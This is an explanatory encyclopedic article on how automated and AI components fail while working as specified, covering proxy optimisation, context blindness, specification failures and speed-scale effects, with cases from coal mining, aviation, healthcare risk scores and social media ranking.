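# Failure modes of AI components in socio-technical systems

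## Automated components and the work systems around them

Failure modes of AI components in socio-technical systems are the ways in which an automated component of an organisation can run exactly as its builders intended and still damage the work it is meant to help. Hospitals, banks, airlines and websites use many automated components, such as risk scores, alarms, autopilots and programs that rank news feeds. Some learn from data and others follow fixed rules. The failures arise from how the component interacts with the people, procedures and equipment around it, so an engineer who examines only the component can easily miss them.

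A socio-technical system, or work system, is the people, rules, tools and automated parts that together get a job done. Alter (2014), in *Notes on Work System Concepts*, describes a work system as one in which people, machines or both perform work, using information, technology and other resources, to produce particular products or services. A component is one automated part of a work system.

Suppose a bakery buys a program to plan its baking. Each evening the program reads the till record, averages the loaves sold on the same weekday over the past four weeks, and prints the number to bake. For Tuesdays the number is 60. The baker makes 60 loaves and sells the last one at eleven. Twenty more people come in before closing, find the shelf empty and go to the supermarket. Because they buy nothing, the till doesn't record them, so the program counts 60 sales again and prints 60 for the following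 Tuesday. An accuracy check would show zero error every week, even though a quarter of the people who wanted bread left without any.

The program's behaviour is locally coherent, meaning it is correct given the component's own inputs, rules and objective. It is not a malfunction, in which a coding error or a broken part makes the component depart from its specification. Local coherence is a low standard, because it means only that someone who had just the till record and the averaging rule to go by would find no fault.

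The program also took the baker away from the counter at noon, where he could see people leaving without bread. He now bakes to the program's list and goes home at nine. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) makes the general point that automation changes the work people do as well as taking over part of it.

### Where the ideas come from

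The habit of judging tools and work organisation together comes from British coal mining. In 1949 the industry was newly nationalised, productivity had not kept pace with the increase in machinery, and absenteeism averaged 20 per cent. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Tavistock Institute in London, went back to his old colliery and visited a new seam. Groups of men there, unusually, swapped jobs and shifts and largely supervised themselves, with high output and few accidents.

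The regional coal board did not want publicity for an alternative to the conventional method of mining, so Trist and Bamforth (1951) wrote about the conventional method in *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting*. Each man on a long mechanised coal face had one task, and supervisors did the coordinating that small teams had once done themselves. They argued that mechanisation had broken up the social arrangements that made the older work manageable.

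Firm numbers came later, from a comparison of two Durham coal faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. Trist, Higgin and colleagues report it in *Alternative Work Organizations*, a revision of chapters from their 1963 book. The conventional face had 14 separate groups, each with its own task and pay. On the composite face, 41 men worked as one team, rotated through the jobs and shared one pay packet equally.

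Management paid the conventional cuttermen by the yard, so they focused on yardage and left the fillers to dig out any coal they missed. The fillers earned by the ton and set the roof supports without much thought for the pullers, who had to move the conveyor on the next shift. The pullers left old supports lying in the track of the cutting machine. Work that one group made for another took up 25 per cent of all the time spent at the face, but nobody objected much because the extra work was paid.

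The conventional face was behind schedule in 69 per cent of its cycles, compared with 5 per cent for the composite face. Men were absent for 20.0 per cent of possible shifts on the conventional face and 8.2 per cent on the composite one. The conventional face produced 78 per cent of its estimated potential output, after an allowance for its poorer haulage, while the composite face produced 95 per cent. The managers of the conventional pit had commended the seam as a very normal operation because they were so used to the lag that they considered it natural.

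Trist and colleagues acknowledge that this compares only one face with another, and they claim to have established the direction of the effect, not its size. In a later summary, Trist reports 25 per cent more output than on a comparison face "similar in every respect" except work organisation. In the original record, however, the coal height, the amount of stone and the haulage all differed, and the researchers had to adjust for them. Their second comparison was between two adjacent composite teams with identical technology and the same pay agreement. The team that shared its jobs more freely did only 2 to 3 per cent better, though it did better in every period.

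Even so, both pits used the same cutting technology, so it cannot explain the gap. Inspecting the coal cutter would not have shown an engineer why the coal was late. Trist concluded that the basic unit of study should be the work system rather than the single job, and that results depend on how well people and equipment fit together.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), worried about machines that, unlike the cutterman, could not detect the mess they left. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) warned that a decision-making machine that cannot learn "will be completely literal-minded" (the wording is from his 1954 revision). He illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at the factory.

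Wiener did not think that making machines able to learn would solve the problem. He compared a learning machine to the djinnee in the bottle, which does not have to decide as its owner would have. Much of what people now call AI learns from data, so the comparison applies to it too. Wiener also thought that an army or a corporation could be a machine in the same sense if it used its people as cogs. The 14 groups in Durham come close to that description.

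Ten years later, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) added speed to the warning. If a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that people cannot interfere once they have started it, he argued, they should be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. For example, a bottle factory run for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

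In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025), who studies how people and automation work together, interprets Wiener's 1950 warning slightly differently. He sees the danger in a system that cannot determine whether its model of the world matches the world it is in, and so may take actions that suit the model but not the actual situation. This is a fair extension of Wiener's warning rather than a restatement, because the trouble in *The Monkey's Paw* lies in the wish, while in Woods's version it lies in the model. A machine can have the right goal and the wrong model, or the reverse.

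The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 led Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, to write *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow (2012) restates its thesis in *Getting to Catastrophe*. In a normal accident, or system accident, everyone tries very hard to play safe, but two or more failures interact in a way that nobody expected, and a cascade follows. Perrow attributes the unexpected interaction to complexity and the cascade to tight coupling, meaning links so close that trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. He favoured modular designs that keep a failure within its module. Where modular design was impossible and the potential for catastrophe was high, he thought society should give up the technology.

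Perrow defined the category narrowly. He excluded Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he blamed on management; at Fukushima the utility chose to ignore warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. His accidents also begin with failed parts, whereas the bakery lost customers without any part failing. His advice to look at the connections between parts still applies. Woods reports a 2025 re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents that supports this for modern automation. Automated systems counteracted crews' attempts to recover, hid the misbehaviour of other automated systems, and spread failures that would otherwise have stayed isolated. The crews also did much of the rescuing by reconfiguring the automation in flight.

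### What components do, and who acts on them

Components differ a good deal in how many people stand between their output and its effect. Four roles cover most cases.

| Role | What it receives | What it puts out | Who acts on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Facts about one case, such as a patient's test results or a loan application | A score, a forecast or a few options | A professional, who may overrule it |
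| Monitoring | A continuing stream of readings | An alert, or silence | Whoever is on duty |
| Recommendation | A record of what someone has clicked, watched or bought, and a stock of items | An ordered list | The person who reads the list and picks from it |
| Direct control | Sensor readings and a target | A command | A machine or another program, perhaps with a person supervising |

The bakery's program is decision support because it prints a number and leaves the baking to the baker. A monitor's silence is also output, since a nurse who hears no alarm stays where she is. A recommender's users make choices that become its next input. If they can only click on what it lists, it partly produces its own evidence, much as the bakery's program does when it caps the sales it will later read.

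A component with direct control acts without a person in between. The flight software of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Software agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as booking travel or changing code, also have direct control if they may make the payment or install the change themselves. A component's authority is what it may do without a person's approval. Woods expects people to delegate more authority as software becomes more capable, and expects the consequences of misbehaviour to grow accordingly.

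The boundaries between these roles are not sharp. Parasuraman and colleagues split a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and a designer can automate each of these to a different degree. A hospital that starts ordering a test automatically whenever a risk score passes a threshold has turned decision support into control without changing the scoring code. A similar shift happens less visibly when doctors are too busy to question the score.

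### Four failure modes

Wiener's bottle factory, with a few added details, can illustrate all four. A controller sets the speed of the production line, and it works perfectly.

*Wrong-signal optimisation* is improving a measurable proxy for the outcome people want without improving the outcome itself, or while making it worse. For example, a factory controller keeps increasing the number of bottles made after orders stop, although the owner wants bottles sold.

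*Context blindness* is acting correctly for an assumed situation that differs from the actual one. For example, the controller's settings suit last summer's orders, but the largest customer has since switched to cans.

A *specification failure* occurs when a component does what its specification states, but the specification omits or misstates what the work requires. For example, a factory owner asks for maximum output, and the component keeps the production line running after the warehouse is full because nobody specified that it should stop.

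*Speed-scale amplification* occurs when the harm from an error grows because a component repeats it faster, or in more places, than anyone can correct it. For example, a plant's controller can produce six months of unwanted bottles before the owner finds out. If he has installed the same controller in twenty plants, unwanted bottles pile up in all of them.

A wrong signal, a mistaken context or a faulty specification can each produce a wrong action on its own. Speed and scale do not cause errors, but they multiply the effects of errors that occur. If a fast controller makes the right number of bottles in twenty plants, its speed and scale are not a problem.

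One incident can show several failure modes at once, as this one does, and the boundaries between the sources are not firm. Counting sales instead of output would probably have saved the owner, and a rule about the warehouse might have too, so investigators could about equally well call the case a wrong signal or a specification failure. The distinction matters more when someone has to choose a repair. If the warehouse rule were the only change, the controller would still run at last summer's rate until the building was full of bottles that nobody wants.

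## Telling these failures apart from malfunctions

When a work system goes wrong, the first step is to find out whether a component broke its specification. If it did, correcting the code or replacing the part should fix the problem. Otherwise, a programmer can search the code for weeks without finding a fault, and people may conclude from a log of correct outputs that the component had no part in the damage.

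### The world, the specification and the requirement

Two software researchers, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, worked out a scheme for this in the 1990s and set it out in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). It keeps three kinds of statement apart. A requirement, R, is something that must be true in the world for the work to succeed. A specification, S, is what engineers build the component to do, stated in terms of its inputs and outputs. An environment assumption, W, is a fact about the world that must hold if meeting S is to satisfy R. The three should fit together like this:

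W, S ⊢ R

The symbol in the middle means that anyone could deduce R from W and S without knowing anything else about the world.

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses a lift as an example. The requirement is that the car should come to the floor where someone has pressed the button. The controller can only switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor. Two facts about the equipment make this sufficient: the sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. The specification is therefore just to switch the motor off when the sensor comes on. The car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is level enough to walk out.

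If the lift fails to meet R, then the deduction is unsound, W is false, or S is false.

A coding error might make the controller react to the sensor a second late, so that the car overshoots the floor. In this case S is false, and the failure is a malfunction.

Or suppose the building's owner fits a faster motor. The car now coasts 11 inches instead of 8 and stops 2.75 inches above the floor, so people trip. This failure is context blindness, because the controller satisfied S exactly but W, which was true when the lift opened, is now false.

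If S also has the controller answer the nearest call first, a passenger on the top floor of a busy building may wait all morning while calls keep coming between the lower floors. R then fails even though everything in W is true and the program follows S. This is a specification failure, because W and S never guaranteed R, or guaranteed only a weaker requirement that somebody wrote down in place of the real one.

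In this scheme, wrong-signal optimisation is the case where S sets an objective on a proxy. Suppose the controller must minimise the average waiting time, calculated from the calls it has answered. The argument from S to R then needs the extra assumption that a lower average means better service, but a controller that never answers the top floor can have an excellent average. The case deserves its own name because the optimiser can itself make the assumption fail. The eight inches of coasting stay true until somebody changes the motor, whereas an optimiser keeps moving towards whatever scores well, which can include situations where the proxy no longer tracks the outcome.

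Jackson adds two complications. The first is that sometimes no specification can meet the requirement. Suppose the owner wants the lift to cancel a request when the passenger who made it gets out early. No program can do this until someone changes the equipment, because ordinary lift equipment can't detect who pressed the button or who left. The second is that W must describe the world as it will be once the machine is in use, and Jackson warns that changes in people's habits and skills are notoriously hard to predict. The bakery's program, for example, ended the baker's habit of being at the counter at noon.

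A false assumption can also go unnoticed in a chain of reasonable ones. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde imagines a car that releases its own handbrake when the driver wants to set off. The software can't detect what the driver wants, so the engineers reason that a driver who wants to set off presses the accelerator, that pressing it raises the engine speed, and that the software should therefore release the brake when the engine speed rises. But on a hot day the air conditioning also raises the engine speed. The handbrake then releases when the driver doesn't want to set off, even though the sensor reading is accurate and the software follows its rule.

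### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. A pilot and a passenger died. According to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), the crew had been warned of windshear (a sudden change in the wind) and flew about 20 knots faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual advised. They also banked right against a crosswind, with a tailwind of 18 knots, which was above the limit of 10.

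An A320 slows down on the ground using spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and reduce their lift, and thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. The aircraft's automatic systems allowed the spoilers to rise only if the shock absorbers on both main landing-gear legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers worked only if both shock absorbers were compressed, regardless of wheel speed. The crew could not override either condition.

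The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, at a ground speed of 170 knots. The left landing gear leg registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The pilots had been trying the wheel brakes since the first touch, and had set the levers to full reverse five seconds before the left leg registered contact. The spoilers and reversers began to operate once the left leg took the load, and the wheel brakes followed about four seconds later. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots.

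The requirement is that the braking devices work when the aircraft is on the runway and that the reversers do not deploy in the air. S consists of the conditions on load and wheel speed. The first part of the requirement follows from S only if W includes an assumption such as that an aircraft that has landed is pressing on both main legs or, for the spoilers, spinning both sets of wheels. This assumption was false for nine seconds at Warsaw. Under the scheme, the braking logic is therefore a case of context blindness, because it acted correctly for an aircraft that was still flying.

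Van Lamsweerde, who credits the example to Jackson, gives a simpler version of the false assumption, that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. That assumption fails when tyres skate on a film of water, and the investigators thought the aircraft aquaplaned, probably from the beginning of its run. But wheel speed played no part in releasing the reversers, so the simpler version cannot account for the whole delay, and the uncompressed left landing gear leg matters more.

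O'Reilly's *Reliability requirements*, an extract from a software engineering textbook, says the inquiry found that the braking software had operated according to its specification. The investigators said much the same thing in different words. They found the aircraft serviceable, set out the conditions, and recorded that the devices responded when the left leg touched down.

They named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident, and said that design features of the aircraft had affected the crew's actions. Both parts of that judgement look right. Rough arithmetic from the recorded speeds suggests that the aircraft would have stopped just short of the runway's end if it had braked at the same rate from the first touch. It should also have stopped in time if it had landed at normal speed and within the wind limit, since the operations manual gave a total landing distance of 1,964 metres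 for a 10-knot tailwind and 6 millimetres of water. The W, S, R scheme can be used to classify the component's failure, but not to apportion blame for an accident.

### What engineers mean by fault, failure and safety

Much of the argument over such cases comes from the word "failure". *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions in computing. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. At Warsaw, the fault would be the landing condition the designers chose, the error would be that the computers treated a landed aircraft as airborne, and the failure would be that the spoilers stayed down.

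Avizienis and colleagues say a service can fail either because it does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. So the A320's braking failed in their sense without malfunctioning. Both descriptions are correct, but people who use only one of them can disagree without realizing that they mean different things by "failed". This explains some of the dispute over whether the Boeing 737 MAX's automation failed.

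Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, describes this distinction in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) as one between reliability and safety, and argues that neither implies the other. Reliability concerns S, because a reliable component keeps doing what its specification states, while safety concerns R. One of her examples is almost the reverse of Warsaw, because the software registered a landing that hadn't happened. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost in 1999, most probably because the jolt of its unfolding legs produced a signal that the software treated as touchdown, so it shut off the engines while the craft was still well above the ground. The legs and sensors behaved as expected, and the software handled the signal as its written requirements specified, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the crash.

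Car makers use two standards to separate these failures from malfunctions. ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise without any fault, when road conditions trigger "functional insufficiencies" (gaps in the specification, or limits on what the sensors and algorithms can do). If an emergency-braking system misses a pedestrian, ISO 26262 applies when the camera has lost power, and ISO 21448 applies when the camera works as built but low sun blinds it. The boundary between the standards does not quite match the W, S, R scheme, because ISO 26262 defines malfunctioning behaviour relative to the design intent. A system that follows a badly written specification, against what its designers meant, can therefore fall under ISO 26262 even though its code has no faults.

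### A test for malfunction

Someone investigating an incident can tell these failures apart from malfunctions by asking whether code that met its specification perfectly would have prevented the harm.

To tell these failures apart from malfunctions, an investigator works out what a perfect implementation of the specification in force at the time would have produced from the inputs the component actually received. If that output differs from the real one and would have prevented the damage, the component malfunctioned. If the outputs match, the investigator can leave the code alone and examine the assumptions, then the argument that meeting the specification satisfies the requirement.

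A perfect computer at Warsaw would have received the same signal from the uncompressed left landing gear leg and withheld the thrust reversers for the same nine seconds, so the harm would still have occurred. A perfect bakery program would still print 60. By contrast, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $440 million in under an hour in 2012 after a malfunction. Correctly installed software would not have sent the stray orders that the speed of trading then multiplied.

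The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, also counts as a malfunction by this test, and Jackson uses it as his example of relatively straightforward programming error. But an earlier model, the Therac-20, contained one of the same coding errors and hurt nobody, because it had hardware interlocks that the makers left out of the Therac-25. An investigator who correctly identified a malfunction in the code and stopped there would have overlooked the lack of interlocks.

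The test also has to be applied to each part separately. When a broken sensor feeds correct software, the sensor has malfunctioned, while the software is relying on a false assumption about the world. Jackson points out that the line between machine and environment is relative in the same way, since to the people who write an operating system's core, the other programs on the same computer are part of the environment.

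Testing each component separately may not reveal the cause of a failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. The technician does the wrong thing, although no individual component appears to have failed. The fault is in how the components work together. Perhaps nobody specified that any of them should check the procedure's date.

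### Components without a full specification

The test assumes that there is a specification to consult, and even conventional software may not have a clear one. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, rewrote the crew manual's description of the A320's braking systems in a formal notation and found that this helped to expose ambiguities and gaps. The Warsaw investigators wrote in their history of the flight that the wheel brakes did not operate until the wheels reached 72 knots, but in their description of the aircraft they wrote that the brakes depended instead on a reference speed calculated by a computer. This inconsistency does not change the verdict on the spoilers and reversers, but nobody could determine from the report alone whether the wheel brakes met their specification.

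These failures are much harder to tell apart from malfunctions when a component learns from data. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) contrasts such components with ordinary code, for which modern programming languages make it possible to prove before release that a module implements its specification. Learning systems are poorly suited to such proofs because their builders supply examples and an objective instead of writing rules.

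Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) applied Zave and Jackson's scheme to such a component in *From Failure to Alignment*, using the example of an automatic brake. The brake combines a learned pedestrian detector with a conventional controller that brakes when the detector reports someone close. They generated varied scenes in a driving simulator and found cases where the car did not brake properly. Some involved children, who appear small to the camera, and others involved bad weather or people crossing from left to right.

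Whether a detector malfunctioned when it missed a child depends on its specification. If the specification is to detect every pedestrian, it malfunctioned. If the specification is to find 99 per cent of the pedestrians in a test set, a detector that misses the child may still meet it fully. If the specification is only the training procedure, the detector met that too. The injured family and the manufacturer will naturally choose different specifications, and after the event there may be no document showing which one applies.

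The best remedy is probably to write a partial specification beforehand that states the conditions in which the component must work and the error rate people will tolerate. The test then applies at least to what the specification covers. Bennaceur and colleagues do part of this by counting a failure against the system only if it happens within the declared operating conditions. They treat a miss in extreme fog as a sign that someone defined those conditions badly. They don't claim that their search finds every failure, since it covers only the kinds of variation someone thought to include.

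The conditions are hard to write down. Knauss (2025), in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, observes that assumptions about a model's operating context are often implicit, for example in the choice of training data. If the training pictures contain few children, the detector is in effect built on the assumption that pedestrians are adult-sized, even though nobody wrote down or approved that assumption.

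After finding a failure, Bennaceur and colleagues allow three kinds of repair: change the system, refine the requirement, or revise the stated assumptions. Revising the assumptions to exclude heavy rain protects people only if something also stops the car from driving itself in heavy rain. The revision is tempting because it restores the argument on paper even without that safeguard.

Pan and colleagues list the lack of an agreed definition of failure among the main problems in AI reliability. They classify wrong predictions, and the drift of real data away from the training data, as technical component failures. The W, S, R scheme treats drift as a false assumption about the world, and the component may be as good as when it was released. Either convention can work, but an organisation's incident counts will mean little unless it picks one.

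### Whether these are all just requirements bugs

A software engineer may object that these failures need no new vocabulary. If the program meets its specification and people still get hurt, somebody wrote the wrong specification, and engineers have known about such requirements bugs for decades. When software satisfies its specification with disastrous results, Jackson also attributes the failure to errors in requirements engineering, including faulty reasoning about the environment.

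The objection is right about where many of the mistakes lie. Someone could have written a different landing condition for the A320, and "the code was correct" should not excuse whoever decided what the code should do. But the word "just" wrongly implies that careful writers could find all these bugs.

Jackson's own paper gives a reason to doubt it. Engineers have built computers so that formal statements about them hold for practical purposes, but nobody has done that for weather or customers. He writes that any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions. Some assumptions are also true when reviewed and become false later, as in the bottle factory, where a reviewer would have been right to approve the settings last summer.

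Some specifications are also compromises, and calling one side of a compromise a bug is misleading. The A320's strict conditions kept the reversers from deploying in the air. In 1991, a reverser on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 deployed in flight over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. A looser condition would have helped flight 2904 but might have slightly raised the risk of an in-flight deployment. The Warsaw investigators' recommendation reflects this trade-off. They asked Airbus to analyse whether crews could have an emergency override, not to abolish the conditions.

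Programmers find coding errors by testing whether a program does what its specification requires. These tests can't expose a false assumption or a missing requirement in the specification, however many are run, because the program will pass them. To find those problems, someone has to compare the specification with the work the system is meant to support.

### Whether "it worked as designed" is a legal defence

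Showing that a product worked as designed is not, on its own, a defence in the European Union. The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court therefore judges the product against that standard, regardless of the manufacturer's specification, and must consider the product's design and any ability to keep learning after release. Conformity with the design is not among the exemptions in Article 11. The closest exemptions are that the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, and that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover it.

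Even so, the difference between a malfunction and a locally coherent failure affects how hard a case is to prove. Under Article 10 of the directive, courts must presume a defect when the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. Someone hurt by a component that ran properly can't use this rule, although a court may still presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the defect is likely. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a baker who had only lost sales would have to rely on his contract with the supplier.

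American recall law also covers designs that work as intended. The federal vehicle safety statute includes defects in "performance", and its definition of safety refers to unreasonable risks from a vehicle's design. In early 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because a test version of its driver-assistance software could let them roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Tesla had designed the feature deliberately and knew of no crashes or injuries from it. It agreed to the recall after meeting with the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and removed the feature with a software update, so no court had to decide whether the design was a defect.

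A larger Tesla recall, of about two million cars in December 2023, concerned how drivers interacted with the component. The stated defect was that the controls on Autosteer might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla did not accept the regulator's analysis but recalled the cars anyway.

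## Checking whether a component optimises the wrong signal

An investigator who has ruled out a malfunction can next check what the component measures. Most proxies are adopted because the outcome people want can't be observed, takes years to appear, or costs too much to measure, while a number that usually changes with it is already in a database.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives several examples of algorithms that predict a substitute for the intended outcome. Employers want to know who would do a job well, but their files show only whom they hired before. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud depends on intent, which is hard to establish, so the department instead used claims that contained an inaccuracy, including honest mistakes. Checking an algorithm's accuracy against the same records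 can't expose the substitution.

### How selection widens the gap

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart had in mind people who change their behaviour in response to the target, but a short calculation shows that part of the effect appears even when nobody responds.

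Let V be the value that people want and M the proxy, with M = V + e. Suppose V follows a normal distribution with mean μ, and the error e is normal with mean zero and independent of V. To find the V to expect at a given M, look for a number k that makes V − kM uncorrelated with M. The covariance of the two is Var(V) − k(Var(V) + Var(e)), which is zero when

k = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e)).

Normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so V − kM has the same mean, μ − kμ, whatever M happens to be. Adding kM back gives

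E[V | M = m] = μ + k(m − μ).

If V and e have equal variances, k is one half, and on average only half of any apparent gain is real.

Suppose a baker tries out new recipes and a panel scores them. True quality averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the panel's error also has a standard deviation of 10. A recipe that scores 80 then has an expected quality of 65. If the baker tries ten recipes and keeps the top scorer, it will on average score about 72 and have a true quality of about 61. If he tries 1,000, those averages rise to about 96 and 73. The longer search finds a better recipe, but the gap between score and quality roughly doubles, from 11 points to 23. A program can easily compare millions of options, far more than a baker would try.

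Choosing the highest score works much less well if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose a clerk mistakenly adds 100 points in one tasting in a thousand. A recipe that scores 150 almost certainly owes its score to this mistake, so its expected quality is about 50, which is lower than that of a recipe scoring 80. The highest-scoring of 1,000 recipes now has an average quality of about 60, slightly less than the highest-scoring of ten. With a normal V and an error that follows a power law, the expected V falls back to the average as M grows. (If V is heavy-tailed and the errors are modest, extreme scores mostly reflect real differences in V.) Designers rarely know how the error is distributed at such extreme scores, because few past cases have them.

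Errors can also differ by group. Suppose the panel marks rye bread down by 10 points on average, although rye recipes are as good as wheat ones. A rye recipe that scores 70 then has an expected quality of 65, compared with 60 for a wheat recipe with the same score. With a pass mark of 50, half the wheat recipes and about a quarter of the rye recipes pass. With a pass mark of 80, about 17 in 1,000 wheat recipes and two in 1,000 rye recipes pass. The same bias therefore halves the rye pass rate at the lower mark and cuts it about sevenfold at the higher one.

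In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) measured how a model passes on bias in its training scores, using 1,112 real applications to a master's programme. They treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as the truth. They then added a random bonus to the men's scores, subtracted a similar amount from the women's, and trained a model on the altered scores. When the average bonus reached 2.5 points, the top fifth of the model's ranking contained practically no women. Leaving gender out of the inputs did not help, because a model could infer it almost perfectly from the essays, letters and CVs. Since the researchers added the bias themselves, the results are not evidence about the programme's actual admissions.

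### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-known case in decision support is a commercial risk score that American health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra help. It affected millions of people. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains that the system automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored in the 97th percentile or above. It flagged those from the 55th to the 96th percentile for possible enrolment, depending on their doctor's opinion.

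*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared a healthcare algorithm's risk scores with patients' health records. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, they had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses. The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted future healthcare costs, as it was built to do, about equally well for both groups. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, because access to care is unequal. Cost therefore understates need more for Black patients than for White patients.

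An algorithm that forecasts cost perfectly can still misjudge need. Suppose that full treatment costs $2,000 a year for each chronic illness, and that a programme takes everyone whose annual costs will reach $8,000. People in group A get full treatment, so they qualify with four illnesses. People in group B get only three quarters of the treatment they need, at $1,500 per illness, so someone with five illnesses costs $7,500 and does not qualify. If each group has 50 people with four illnesses, 30 with five and 20 with six, the programme takes 100 people from group A and 20 from group B. Group B has half the need but gets a sixth of the places, even though every cost forecast is correct.

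Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving additional help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The 46.5 per cent figure comes from a simulation in which they replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. It therefore measures the size of the disparity, and a hospital that only trained a new score on health records should expect a smaller change.

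The researchers took the result to the algorithm's developer, and Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that the two were working together on a repair. A trial version that predicted health as well as cost reduced the bias, measured as the excess of chronic illnesses among Black patients at a given score, by 84 per cent. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* also gives this figure. The developer needed no new data for this change because the records already held the diagnoses.

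In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a rule against discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients. It required health providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Providers could miss a score that predicts cost without using race as an input, although the rule's general ban on discrimination would still cover it. Neither the rule nor the repair shows how many hospitals have stopped using cost as a proxy for need.

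### What clicks and replies measure

Programs that rank social media feeds mostly predict engagement, such as whether someone will like, share, reply to or linger on a post. There is a serious case for using engagement. Economists tend to trust what people do over what they say, since survey answers may fail to predict behaviour and people sometimes answer to please whoever is asking. Engagement data are also plentiful, while few users fill in surveys. In Twitter's own randomised experiments, people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed than with a chronological one.

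For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected two sets of tweets for each user: the first ten that the ranking algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. One of the questions asked them directly whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

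Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62 per cent expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological set, and 46 per cent expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 38 per cent. Users felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side after reading the algorithm's selection. They rated the tweets in that selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political ones 0.18 lower. Engagement was therefore a tolerable proxy for what these users wanted from most tweets but a poor one for political tweets, a difference that would be easy to miss in an average over the whole feed.

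Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets by the users' own answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Someone who wants to please users would call this an improvement, but it might not satisfy someone who wants a less hostile public debate. The re-ranking had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform that can choose from all its posts might do better. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit captured single moments, so it did not measure long-term effects.

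An outside auditor can't change the ranking a platform uses. William Brady and colleagues built their own rankings for an experiment on the social network Bluesky, published in *Nature* in May 2026. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, they randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed the newest first, and the third reduced the prominence of the most extreme and prolific accounts.

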